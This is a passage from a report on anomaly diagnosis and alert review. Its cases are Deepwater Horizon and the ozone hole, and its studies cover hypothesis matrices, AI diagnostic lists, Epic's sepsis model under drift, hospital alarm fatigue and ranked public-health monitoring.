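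Notes of the engineer's first interview, in May, contain no such warning, and the Chemical Safety Board was unable to interview either man. The Board thinks the leader called about the next job and mentioned the test only in passing. If so, this was a weak form of escalation, because someone with more expertise heard about the anomaly but nobody asked him to judge it.

The rig also had a mudlogger, a contractor who was supposed to provide a second check on the well data. He sat in a separate cabin, and no one told him about that evening's fluid movements, which affected his readings. He later testified that when he called to ask why the pumps were starting up in an unusual way, an assistant driller told him they were just doing it like that and hung up. Working apart from the crew made him more independent but also deprived him of information he needed to interpret the data.

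### How NASA's flagged readings became the ozone hole

In May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep fall in October ozone over their station at Halley, to below 200 Dobson units in 1983. Dobson units measure the total ozone above a place. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978, but NASA had published nothing about the fall.

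The popular explanation is that software discarded the data. The Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of '84 and the Surprise of '85*, a teaching text, explains that NASA scientists programmed their computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and found the low values only when they went back through the full record. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, had often told much the same story before he investigated it for *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017).

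Two of the scientists involved, Bhartia and McPeters (2018), give a different account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. The satellite measured ultraviolet light, and a program calculated the ozone from it using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, with totals from 200 to 650 units. The program couldn't calculate ozone reliably from readings far outside that range, so it flagged them. Processing was about nine months behind, and the team didn't get to the October 1983 data until June 1984. Bhartia and McPeters say that the team then found the problem within hours and analysed it within days.

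The team first suspected the satellite, which was well past its intended life of one year, but soon ruled this out. They then turned to the ground station at the South Pole, which they had always trusted. Its readings were normal, about twice as high as the satellite's, but they were wrong. According to Schmidt, the station's staff had read the wrong channels on their instrument and didn't report the mistake until 1986. In October 1984, the station sent new data that agreed with the satellite. In December, the NASA team submitted a summary to a conference planned for the following August, but Farman's paper came out before the conference took place.

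Farman remembered it differently. In a British Library interview that a reader quoted under Schmidt's article, he said NASA was flagging about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking at it. The conference summary is good evidence that the team knew about the low values before his paper appeared, but the claim that they noticed within hours depends on their own recollections. Even Farman, the story's best-known critic, acknowledged that NASA had kept the readings, so he didn't think the software had destroyed them.

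In October 1983, Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre that worked on balloons and rockets, asking whether satellites could confirm the low ozone values at Halley. Someone there forwarded the letter to a colleague, but there is no record that it reached the satellite team. Schmidt concludes that poor communication caused more of the delay than overconfidence in an algorithm.

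Two models then had to change. The first was the program's set of profiles, which the team extended below 200 units by extrapolating from existing ones. The extended set was accurate enough to map the hole. The second was the scientific model of the ozone layer, which predicted that CFCs, chemicals then widely used in refrigerators and spray cans, would reduce ozone by about 1% a decade worldwide, with the first signs at a height of about 40 km. The sudden loss over Antarctica every spring did not fit that prediction.

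Farman's team blamed the ozone loss on chlorine from CFCs, but two rival explanations, an upward flow of ozone-poor air and the solar cycle, were still credible in late 1985. In 1986, Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that reactions on polar stratospheric clouds were responsible. NASA's research flights over Antarctica in 1987 provided definitive evidence for the chlorine explanation. The satellite team had corrected its program about three years earlier, without knowing the cause.

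### What the cases leave out

Accident investigators already know the outcome when they study the evidence. The *Chief Counsel's Report* says that the pressure readings were not ambiguous, but also that studying a complete log afterwards is very different from watching one develop. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect of knowing the outcome in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He described unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some participants how they had ended. Those participants rated that ending as more predictable than the other participants did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

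Accident investigations also leave out cases that ended well. Suppose crews explain away an odd reading at 1,000 wells and five of the wells blow out (invented figures). Investigators will find that the crew explained away the reading in all five disasters, although doing so did no harm at the other 995 wells. If the toolpusher really had seen such pressures often, the records of those earlier tests would have been worth examining.

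The ozone story is unrepresentative in the opposite way, because people remember it for readings that turned out to be real, and cases where a team correctly blames its sensor rarely become famous. Schmidt notes that the first explanation for a sudden rise in anomalous data is almost always a faulty sensor.

### Crews that stick to their first diagnosis

Experimenters can give many crews the same emergency and know the right diagnosis in advance. David Woods did this in *Some Results on Operator Performance in Emergency Events* (1984), which analysed 99 simulated emergencies with 23 experienced nuclear power plant crews. The crews noticed about half of their slips in carrying out a plan but none of their wrong diagnoses, which were discovered only when someone from outside the crew intervened. Woods attributed this failure mainly to *fixation*, holding on to a diagnosis as the evidence against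 it builds up.

With only 99 runs, an outcome that never appeared may just be rare. But the pattern matches what happened on the rig, where the same group produced the explanation and judged it.

Better written procedures would have helped the rig's crew, but they don't remove the need for diagnosis. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis observed crews from two nuclear plants in simulated emergencies that the plants' procedures didn't fully cover (*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, 1994). The crews still had to work out for themselves what was happening and whether the prescribed steps made sense.

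Neither study compared crews that had a list of rival explanations with crews that didn't, so the studies can't show whether a list would have reduced fixation or slowed the response.

### A matrix for intelligence analysts

Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, developed the *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), a method intended to prevent fixation that intelligence agencies have long taught. The analyst lists the possible explanations along the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. On the rig, for example, "no flow from the kill line" would have counted against neither good cement nor failed cement with a blocked line, so it couldn't help to choose between them.

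Tests of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) have been disappointing. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Lehner, Adelman and colleagues asked 24 people to investigate an explosion on an American battleship. ACH reduced their tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only among people without professional experience of intelligence analysis.

*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just been trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with analysts who used any method they liked. The ACH group were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts worked much better, reducing the average error by 61%.

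In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel found that trained analysts skipped some of the steps of the method (ACH). They found mixed evidence that ACH reduced bias, and it may have made judgements less consistent.

The experiments mainly tested the matrix, because the analysts without ACH were also judging several hypotheses. The results therefore don't show that considering several explanations is a bad idea. Filling in a matrix also takes time. Five explanations and 20 pieces of evidence require 100 separate judgements, too many for most of the six-minute alert reviews described earlier.

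### Letting the system present the evidence

A computer could do much of that work. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes *evaluative AI*, which can rule out unlikely explanations or suggest new ones without necessarily recommending any. The user picks an explanation to examine, and the system presents the evidence for and against it or compares it with a rival. Miller hopes that people will rely on the evidence rather than on the machine's verdict, because relying on the verdict is how automation bias arises.

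*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of possible skin cancers. It uses a measure called *weight of evidence*, which is usually defined as

weight = log (probability of the evidence if the explanation is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

A weight is positive if the evidence supports the explanation and negative if it counts against it. With base-10 logarithms and the invented figures for the substation's first high reading, the weights are −2.6 for chance, 1.5 for a faulty meter, 1.7 for a network fault and 1.8 for an outdated model. The weights for a network fault and an outdated model are almost equal, although an outdated model was more than twice as probable (48% against 20%). The difference comes from the priors, which the weights leave out. An engineer who saw only the weights would have to supply the priors, so a display should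 probably show the priors too.

Two experiments on Miller's idea had conflicting results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared people who received evidence for several hypotheses with people who received a recommendation and people who received an explanation without a recommendation. Those with the evidence made better decisions and took about as long as those with a recommendation. The study measured decisions by the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Higher scores are worse, so being 90% sure of a wrong answer (0.81) is worse than being 60% sure of it (0.36). The participants with evidence followed wrong advice less often than those with a recommendation, and seem to have been less confident when the AI was wrong.

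*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions. Participants engaged little with the evidence and seemed to think in much the same way as people using an ordinary AI adviser. If they hardly looked at the evidence, we can learn little from the experiment about how useful it would be to someone who did. But a busy reviewer may not look at it either, so low engagement is a serious problem for the evaluative AI design.

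### Lists of possible diagnoses for doctors

Medical researchers have tested lists of possible explanations on professionals. Doctors routinely draw up a *differential diagnosis*, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and AI systems can now suggest such lists.

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, 20 clinicians worked through 302 difficult published cases. For each case, one clinician used search engines and standard medical references, and another also had AMIE, a language model built for diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested physicians in 260 simulated consultations. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* gave half of its 68 participants access to a language model. In a pilot study, *AI-augmented differential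 diagnosis of granulomatous rosacea and lupus miliaris disseminatus faciei*, ten doctors had to tell apart two similar skin diseases in 30 patients.

| Task | Measure | Correct without the AI | Correct with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult published cases | Right diagnosis among ten | 44.4% (with search) | 51.7% |
| Simulated consultations | Right diagnosis among three | 65% | 75% |
| Rheumatology cases for students | Right first choice | 32.4% | 77.5% |
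| Two similar skin diseases | Right diagnosis | 64.7% | 70.3% |

The AI helped most where people were unlikely to think of the answer themselves. In one rheumatology case involving a rare blood vessel inflammation, 85% of students with the language model got the diagnosis right, and none of the students without it did. In the skin study, general practitioners improved by ten percentage points and qualified dermatologists by about three. An AI suggestion can therefore add an explanation that nobody had listed.

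Working alone, AMIE included the right diagnosis in 59.1% of the difficult cases, more often than the clinicians who were using it. The clinicians must have left out some correct suggestions when choosing from its list. Earlier experiments found the same problem when people oversaw an AI that was usually right.

Not every trial found a benefit. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes the evidence as mixed. It includes *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a trial of 50 physicians by Goh, Gallo and colleagues. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

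The same review describes 102,059 online consultations in which doctors saw an AI's list of diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis from the list 84% of the time, and its top entry 61% of the time. These figures can't show how accurate the list was, because the doctors had seen it before deciding. They may have agreed with it, or it may have kept them from considering other diagnoses.

Lists don't seem to slow doctors down much. In the GPT-4 trial, the median was 519 seconds per case with the AI and 565 without. In the skin study, the average fell from 10.7 minutes to 6.4 with assistance. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the doctors in the skin study made their assisted diagnoses second, so practice may have made them faster.

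These trials compare having an AI with not having one. None compares a list of possible diagnoses with a single recommendation from the same AI, so the improvement may come entirely from the AI's medical knowledge rather than the list. *From Evidence to Decision* provides better evidence about the format, although its result has not been consistent across experiments.

### Where cases and experiments disagree

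The experiments with ACH and some details of the Deepwater Horizon case suggest that a list of rival explanations would not have been enough to save the rig. The men discussed the 1,400 psi reading for a long time, and they had already found one real leak. A list might have added "failed cement and a blocked kill line", but they would still have needed to know what readings each explanation predicted, and someone would have had to insist on repeating the test.

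The simulator results and the cases also differ on how much an outsider helps. In Woods's simulations, only outsiders corrected a wrong diagnosis. BP's engineer in Houston was an outsider and, if his later account is right, identified the contradiction within minutes, but he then deferred to the man on the rig. NASA's satellite team overturned their first diagnosis themselves, but they had months to do it and could get new measurements.

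Considering several explanations also appears to take less time in experiments than it did in the field. Participants usually receive all the evidence at the start, so they only have to read it. NASA's team waited about four months for the South Pole data that confirmed their readings. On the rig, repeating the test properly would have delayed the next job. An analyst filling in a matrix or a doctor reading a published case can't order another measurement, so these experiments don't show whether seeing several explanations makes people more likely to get the one reading that would distinguish between them.

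## Sepsis alerts and other warnings in hospitals

A doctor who doubts an alert can usually order another test, which the participants in those experiments could not do. But waiting for the result can be dangerous with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. The early signs of sepsis, such as a fever or a fast pulse, have many other causes. Hospitals have therefore installed software that scans every patient's record and alerts staff when the risk looks high.

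### What the Epic Sepsis Model predicts

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to a large share of American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model combines items from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculates every 15 minutes. The score is meant to be the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours, as Karandeep Singh, who headed the University of Michigan hospital's committee on clinical AI, explained to Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

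Michigan's threshold was 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6. Taken literally, a score of 6 means that the patient has a 6% chance of developing sepsis in that time, so most alerts at this threshold were bound to be false. As with the intrusion monitor, this doesn't make the threshold wrong.

Each hospital decides who receives the alerts. Epic told Healthcare IT News, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a low threshold suits a rapid response team and a higher one suits attending physicians and nurses. The threshold formula leads to the same settings, because a false alarm does more harm when it interrupts a nurse who is looking after other patients.

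Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters, and its definition of sepsis later caused problems. Singh told Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. It dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

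### The test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the scores of 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They used a definition of sepsis closer to those federal agencies use, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays (7%).

At the threshold of 6, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity was 33%. Its precision was 12%, so clinicians would have had to examine about eight patients to find one true case. Rarity alone explained the low precision in the intrusion example, but it doesn't here, because picking patients at random would have given a precision of nearly 7%.

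Wong and colleagues also reported the model's *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Singh told Malcom that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts.

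Many of the 843 patients didn't need the alert, because their doctors had already given them antibiotics in good time. The model flagged only 183 patients whose antibiotics were late, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. At six minutes a check, staff would spend less than four hours to find each of these patients, which might be well worth doing. But this estimate assumes that each stay has only one alert and that staff keep reading them, and both assumptions may be wrong on a busy ward.

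Later work explained part of the weakness. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults in which the model did no better than a coin toss on data from before patients had received tests or treatment. Dutta and colleagues give the AUC as 0.62 without this restriction and 0.47 with it. The model's predictions had apparently depended on signs that doctors were already suspicious, such as a blood test ordered because a patient looked unwell. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, cite a study which found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result.

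### How Michigan switched the model off

Nurses at the Michigan hospital noticed the problem first. Singh recalled that they reported a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable". The hospital's governing committee for clinical AI, which Singh chaired, then decided to stop using the model, and the hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

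Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) give the committee's reasoning in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that Singh co-signed. They attribute the false alerts to changes in the patients that had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. In this report's terms, this was drift, and the committee had concluded that the system's world model was wrong.

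In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) looked for the same rise elsewhere. They compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

| | Third week before | Third week after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

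Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which accounts for some of the rise in the last row. If none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have made 14%. But the cancellations can't explain the additional 410 alerts a day, which must have come from patients who were more seriously ill than usual, or who resembled sepsis patients without having sepsis.

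The study can't separate these two explanations because it didn't measure whether the alerts were right. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalized in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so the alerts may often have identified people in danger. Wong and colleagues are therefore more cautious than the letter, and say only that drift could have caused the rise. They add that even accurate alerts might have prompted the wrong response, since many hospitals designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

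Switching off the model was defensible even without a firm diagnosis of the problem. The hospital could turn it back on at any time, and in the 2018–19 figures it had caught only a third of sepsis cases. Michigan could also do little to repair the model, because it belonged to Epic and its coefficients were fixed.

The letter says the committee decommissioned the model, while the 24-hospital study says the university paused the alerts. "Paused" is more accurate, because Michigan later resumed the version 1 alerts and ran them until it installed a new version in November 2024. Neither account names a substitute for the alerts during the pause, so staff presumably relied on their own judgement and ordinary screening.

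Most changes are harder to spot than a pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues' supplement describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when the hospital switched to record-keeping software that stored the same measurements slightly differently. In another example, the US government introduced new payment codes for sepsis, and recorded cases of its milder form doubled almost immediately. A model trained on bills would have been out of date, even though nurses would have seen no change in the patients.

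The letter therefore gives frontline staff the job of reporting when a model's outputs conflict with their judgement or when their own practice has changed. The committee tracks accuracy, the mix of patients and changes in software, and can have a model retrained or temporarily turned off. The letter also recommends that committees tell staff what happened to their reports, since nurses who hear nothing back have little reason to report again.

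### The second version

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using a single weighted sum, and each hospital trains it on its own past patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and organ damage. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that this definition hadn't existed when the company developed its first model.

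An early independent evaluation by Currey and Tarabichi in 2025 covered the emergency department of a hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients. Dutta and colleagues report that version 2 had an AUC of 0.90 in this evaluation, compared with 0.77 for version 1.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. For each system, they found the threshold at which version 2 would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

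| Health system | Share of visits with sepsis | Threshold needed | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 0.92 |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site. At the same sensitivity, version 1's precision was between 7% and 14%. In the cases that version 2 caught, its score typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. Version 2 seems to depend less than version 1 did on clinicians having acted first.

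The 60% figure leaves out some patients. Version 2 can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who already had sepsis by then and had no blood count result. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. With them included, the model gave an early warning in about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

Precision also depends on what counts as a correct alert. In the table, a visit counts as a success if the score crossed the threshold at any time before sepsis began, even days before. But the software produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse may want to know whether the patient will develop sepsis today. If only sepsis within the next 12 hours counted, staff would face 21 to 35 high scores for each true one. Blocking repeat alerts on the same patient for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but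 it can't make the remaining ones more accurate.

Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, where the model ran silently during 198,494 visits in 2024. They checked its scores against three definitions of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms gave a sensitivity of 82% and a precision of 11%, and about one visit in five would have triggered an alert. Precision at the best-balanced threshold was 7% under the definition the government uses to judge hospitals and 6% under one used to track sepsis nationally. No threshold brought precision above 50% under any definition.

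They found that scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order were about as accurate as the full set, again under Sepsis-3. Using only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. That is much better than version 1's performance on early data, but some of the model's accuracy may still come from what doctors do.

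A fourth evaluation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), covered 31,951 hospital stays and found a sensitivity of 62%, with six false alerts for each true one. Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, but most of its alerts are still false. By Epic's count, more than 100 health care organizations were still using version 1 in August 2025, and 95 were using version 2.

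### TREWS and the patients whose alerts doctors confirmed

Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of their Epic sepsis alerts in 2023, according to the 2026 commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The commentary contrasts Epic's model with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors.

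At one of the hospitals that adopted it, TREWS replaced a simple rule. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes the old system, which displayed a pop-up whenever a patient met two criteria for inflammation and one for organ damage. TREWS prompts a clinician to evaluate the patient and then confirm or dismiss the alert. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry et al., 2022) reported that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. The 89% is only roughly comparable to the 13%, which counts acknowledgements rather than evaluations.

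The study that attracted the most attention followed more than 590,000 patient encounters at five hospitals, and its main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the other patients, after adjustment for measured differences between the groups. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that prompt confirmation was also associated with receiving antibiotics 1.85 hours earlier.

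This does not prove that the system saves lives, because no one assigned patients at random to a fast or slow response, and clinicians' reasons for responding quickly could be connected with survival. Some reviews still treat it as proof. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, for instance, describes mortality as "reduced" when clinicians acted on alerts.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Of 2,000 patients with sepsis, half have textbook symptoms and half have confusing ones. Mortality is 10% in the textbook group and 20% in the confusing group, with or without the alert. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the textbook cases but only 40% of the confusing ones. Mortality is then 13.3% among promptly confirmed patients and 17.5% among the rest. This gap of 4.2 points is larger than the one in the TREWS study, even though the alert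 has no effect on mortality.

Statistical adjustment can remove this bias only to the extent that researchers can tell from the records which cases were confusing. If clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients, the bias could also run the other way, and the true benefit might be larger than 3.3 points. Every patient in the comparison had triggered an alert, so the result is evidence about the effect of how quickly clinicians respond. It provides little evidence about how the same patients would have fared in a hospital without TREWS.

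Comparing a hospital's sepsis mortality before and after it installs alerts can also mislead, because the mix of recorded cases may change. Dutta and colleagues discuss a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the introduction of an alert based on Epic's model. The researchers identified cases from billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder ones. If a hospital with 100 cases and 20 deaths starts recording 50 more mild cases, with one death among them, its mortality falls from 20% to 14% even though no one's treatment has changed.

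*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. This is an association, and it is only as reliable as the studies behind it. Randomized evidence is scarcer and concerns treatment more than survival. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that randomized groups of patients. With a machine-learning alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under standard care. It is reasonable to believe that a good alert speeds up treatment, but how many lives this saves is much less certain.

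### When treatment changes the record

A hospital that wants to retrain its model needs to know which alerts were right, but treatment can obscure this. The grid company had the same problem with transformers that its engineers saved from failure. Treatment can distort the sepsis record in two opposite directions because the Sepsis-3 definition has two parts. Researchers identify suspected infection from orders for a culture and antibiotics, and organ damage from signs that the patient's condition has worsened.

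In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with alerts, 20 would develop sepsis if untreated. Doctors treat all 20 early and prevent organ damage in five, so those five appear in the record as false alarms. Because of the alerts, doctors also order cultures and antibiotics as a precaution for patients among the other 80. Ten of these patients have organ trouble from another cause, such as dehydration, and now meet both parts of the sepsis definition. The record therefore shows 25 cases of sepsis, 15 from the first group and these ten.

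The hospital would calculate a precision of 25%, close to the true 20%. But 15 of the 100 outcomes are wrong, and all 15 would go into the training data. A new model would learn from the five successes that early signs of sepsis are harmless, and from the ten false cases to predict which patients doctors treat after an alert.

Wong and colleagues faced this problem in both of their accuracy studies. In the 2021 study, alerts were live on only two and later three of Michigan's units, so the researchers could exclude the stays that might have been affected. By the 2026 study, staff at all four health systems were receiving alerts. Testing both versions silently would have been better, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The researchers instead compared the recorded rate of sepsis before and after version 2 arrived and found no change. This is some reassurance, but in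 the example above the two errors also partly cancel out in the overall rate.

Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by testing the model silently before deciding whether to use it. A hospital can do this easily only once, because once the model's alerts go live, they influence the records. The health systems in the 2026 study trained version 2 on past patients. If version 1 alerts were live when those patients were in hospital, their influence may have carried over into the new model. Wong and colleagues say that this kind of drift has no standard solution.

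### Drug warnings and bedside alarms

Hospital staff see far more warnings about drugs than about sepsis. When a doctor prescribes a medicine electronically, the software compares it with the patient's other drugs and known allergies and displays a warning if it finds a conflict. The software's world model may be little more than a table of dangerous combinations. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

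Overriding a warning isn't necessarily a mistake. The doctor may know about the interaction and have arranged blood tests to watch for it, or the patient may have taken both drugs safely for years. A high override rate shows that the warnings rarely change what doctors do, but it doesn't show how many of them should have. The rate is most useful for finding table entries that need attention. If doctors override one particular warning 99% of the time, a pharmacist can examine a sample of those prescriptions and decide whether to remove the warning or limit it to patients at higher risk. Without that examination, the hospital might delete a warning that doctors were ignoring out of fatigue.

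Bedside monitors produce even more alerts. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) reports over 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from 77 intensive care beds. Many were silent on-screen messages, but audible alarms still averaged 187 per bed per day. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% false.

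Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms without a better detector. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes a trial on one unit at Boston Medical Center. The hospital widened the default heart rate limits and replaced warnings that stopped by themselves with alarms that a nurse had to deal with. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, and the staff reported no harm from missed events.

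The result is impressive, partly because the old alarms must have been nearly useless if the unit could remove so many without noticeable harm. But the trial covered only one unit and had no comparison group, so it can't rule out rare harm. It also shows a simple kind of revision that requires no retraining. The hospital changed its definition of a normal heart rate after staff had seen thousands of alarms that needed no action. Based on the laboratory experiments, staff should also find the remaining alarms easier to take seriously.

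### How many hospitals check their models

The sepsis studies come mostly from large academic centres with researchers who can test a model. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2023 national survey to describe what other hospitals do. In the survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those used models from the supplier of their electronic records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% said they had checked accuracy on their own patients, and 44% said they had checked for bias.

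These are the hospitals' own answers, and a "check" could mean anything from a full study to a brief look at some charts. Published evaluations are much rarer. According to TechTarget, a review by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, found 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction tools between January 2018 and August 2025, covering 34 sites. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using version 2 of its sepsis model, just one of those tools, in August 2025.

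A sepsis model that works well at one hospital may not work well at another. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. Version 2 trains on local data, but someone still has to choose the alert threshold. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 37 at Emory and 14 at Michigan. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have had fewer alerts but missed more patients, and the drop in alerts might have looked like an improvement.

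Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to check their models locally if they had higher operating margins or had built the models themselves. A small hospital with a purchased model and no analysts may have to rely on its nurses to notice when something is wrong. Nurses at Michigan noticed a flood of alerts, but they would have had much less to report if the model had instead begun to miss more cases.

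## Alert review in security centres and disease surveillance

The Delphi Research Group at Carnegie Mellon University gathers counts of cases, hospitalizations and deaths from across the United States, and its reviewers search them for outbreaks and data errors. The group receives up to 5 million data points a day and had three reviewers.

Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*, describe how their group tried ordinary alerts and abandoned them. The software measured how many standard deviations each figure lay from its recent average and raised an alert when that distance passed a threshold. This produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. Chance alone could account for many of them. If the figures followed a bell curve and the threshold was three standard deviations in either direction, 5 million figures a day would produce about 13,500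 alerts. Grouping the alerts hid important ones, because no one knew in advance which grouping would be useful.

The reviewers gave up on the alerts and went back to browsing charts, guided by intuition and the news. They did this for 120 weeks and missed important events, especially in smaller regions. Public health officials had worried about this because older alerting methods had also neglected small populations.

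### A calm day or a bad threshold?

A reviewer who checked, say, 50 alerts and found nothing could not tell whether the day was calm or the thresholds were wrong. If the thresholds were too low, the one real outbreak might be 8,000 alerts further down, and if they were too high, it might not have raised an alert at all. Adjusting the thresholds until the reviewers were satisfied would not have resolved this uncertainty, because it would have favoured the kinds of anomaly they already knew about.

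The group replaced the alerts with a ranking. The new software scores each data point by how far it departs from the model's prediction and lists the highest scores first. The scores are comparable across millions of data series. The reviewer works down the list and stops when the items no longer seem worth the time. If the ranking is good and the top 20 items are trivial, the rest probably are too, and the reviewer can conclude that the day is calm.

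If the ranking is bad, though, 20 trivial items don't show that the rest are trivial, and the reviewer examines nothing below the point where they stop. Occasionally checking a few items from far down the list would help show whether the scores deserve this much trust.

### What "54 times faster" means

Joshi and colleagues evaluated the system for three months using preregistered measures. During that time they added filters, then maps and summary panels, then a display of how scores had changed as the data were revised. Reviewers recorded 54 times as many events per minute as before, and up to 49 in a session instead of one or two.

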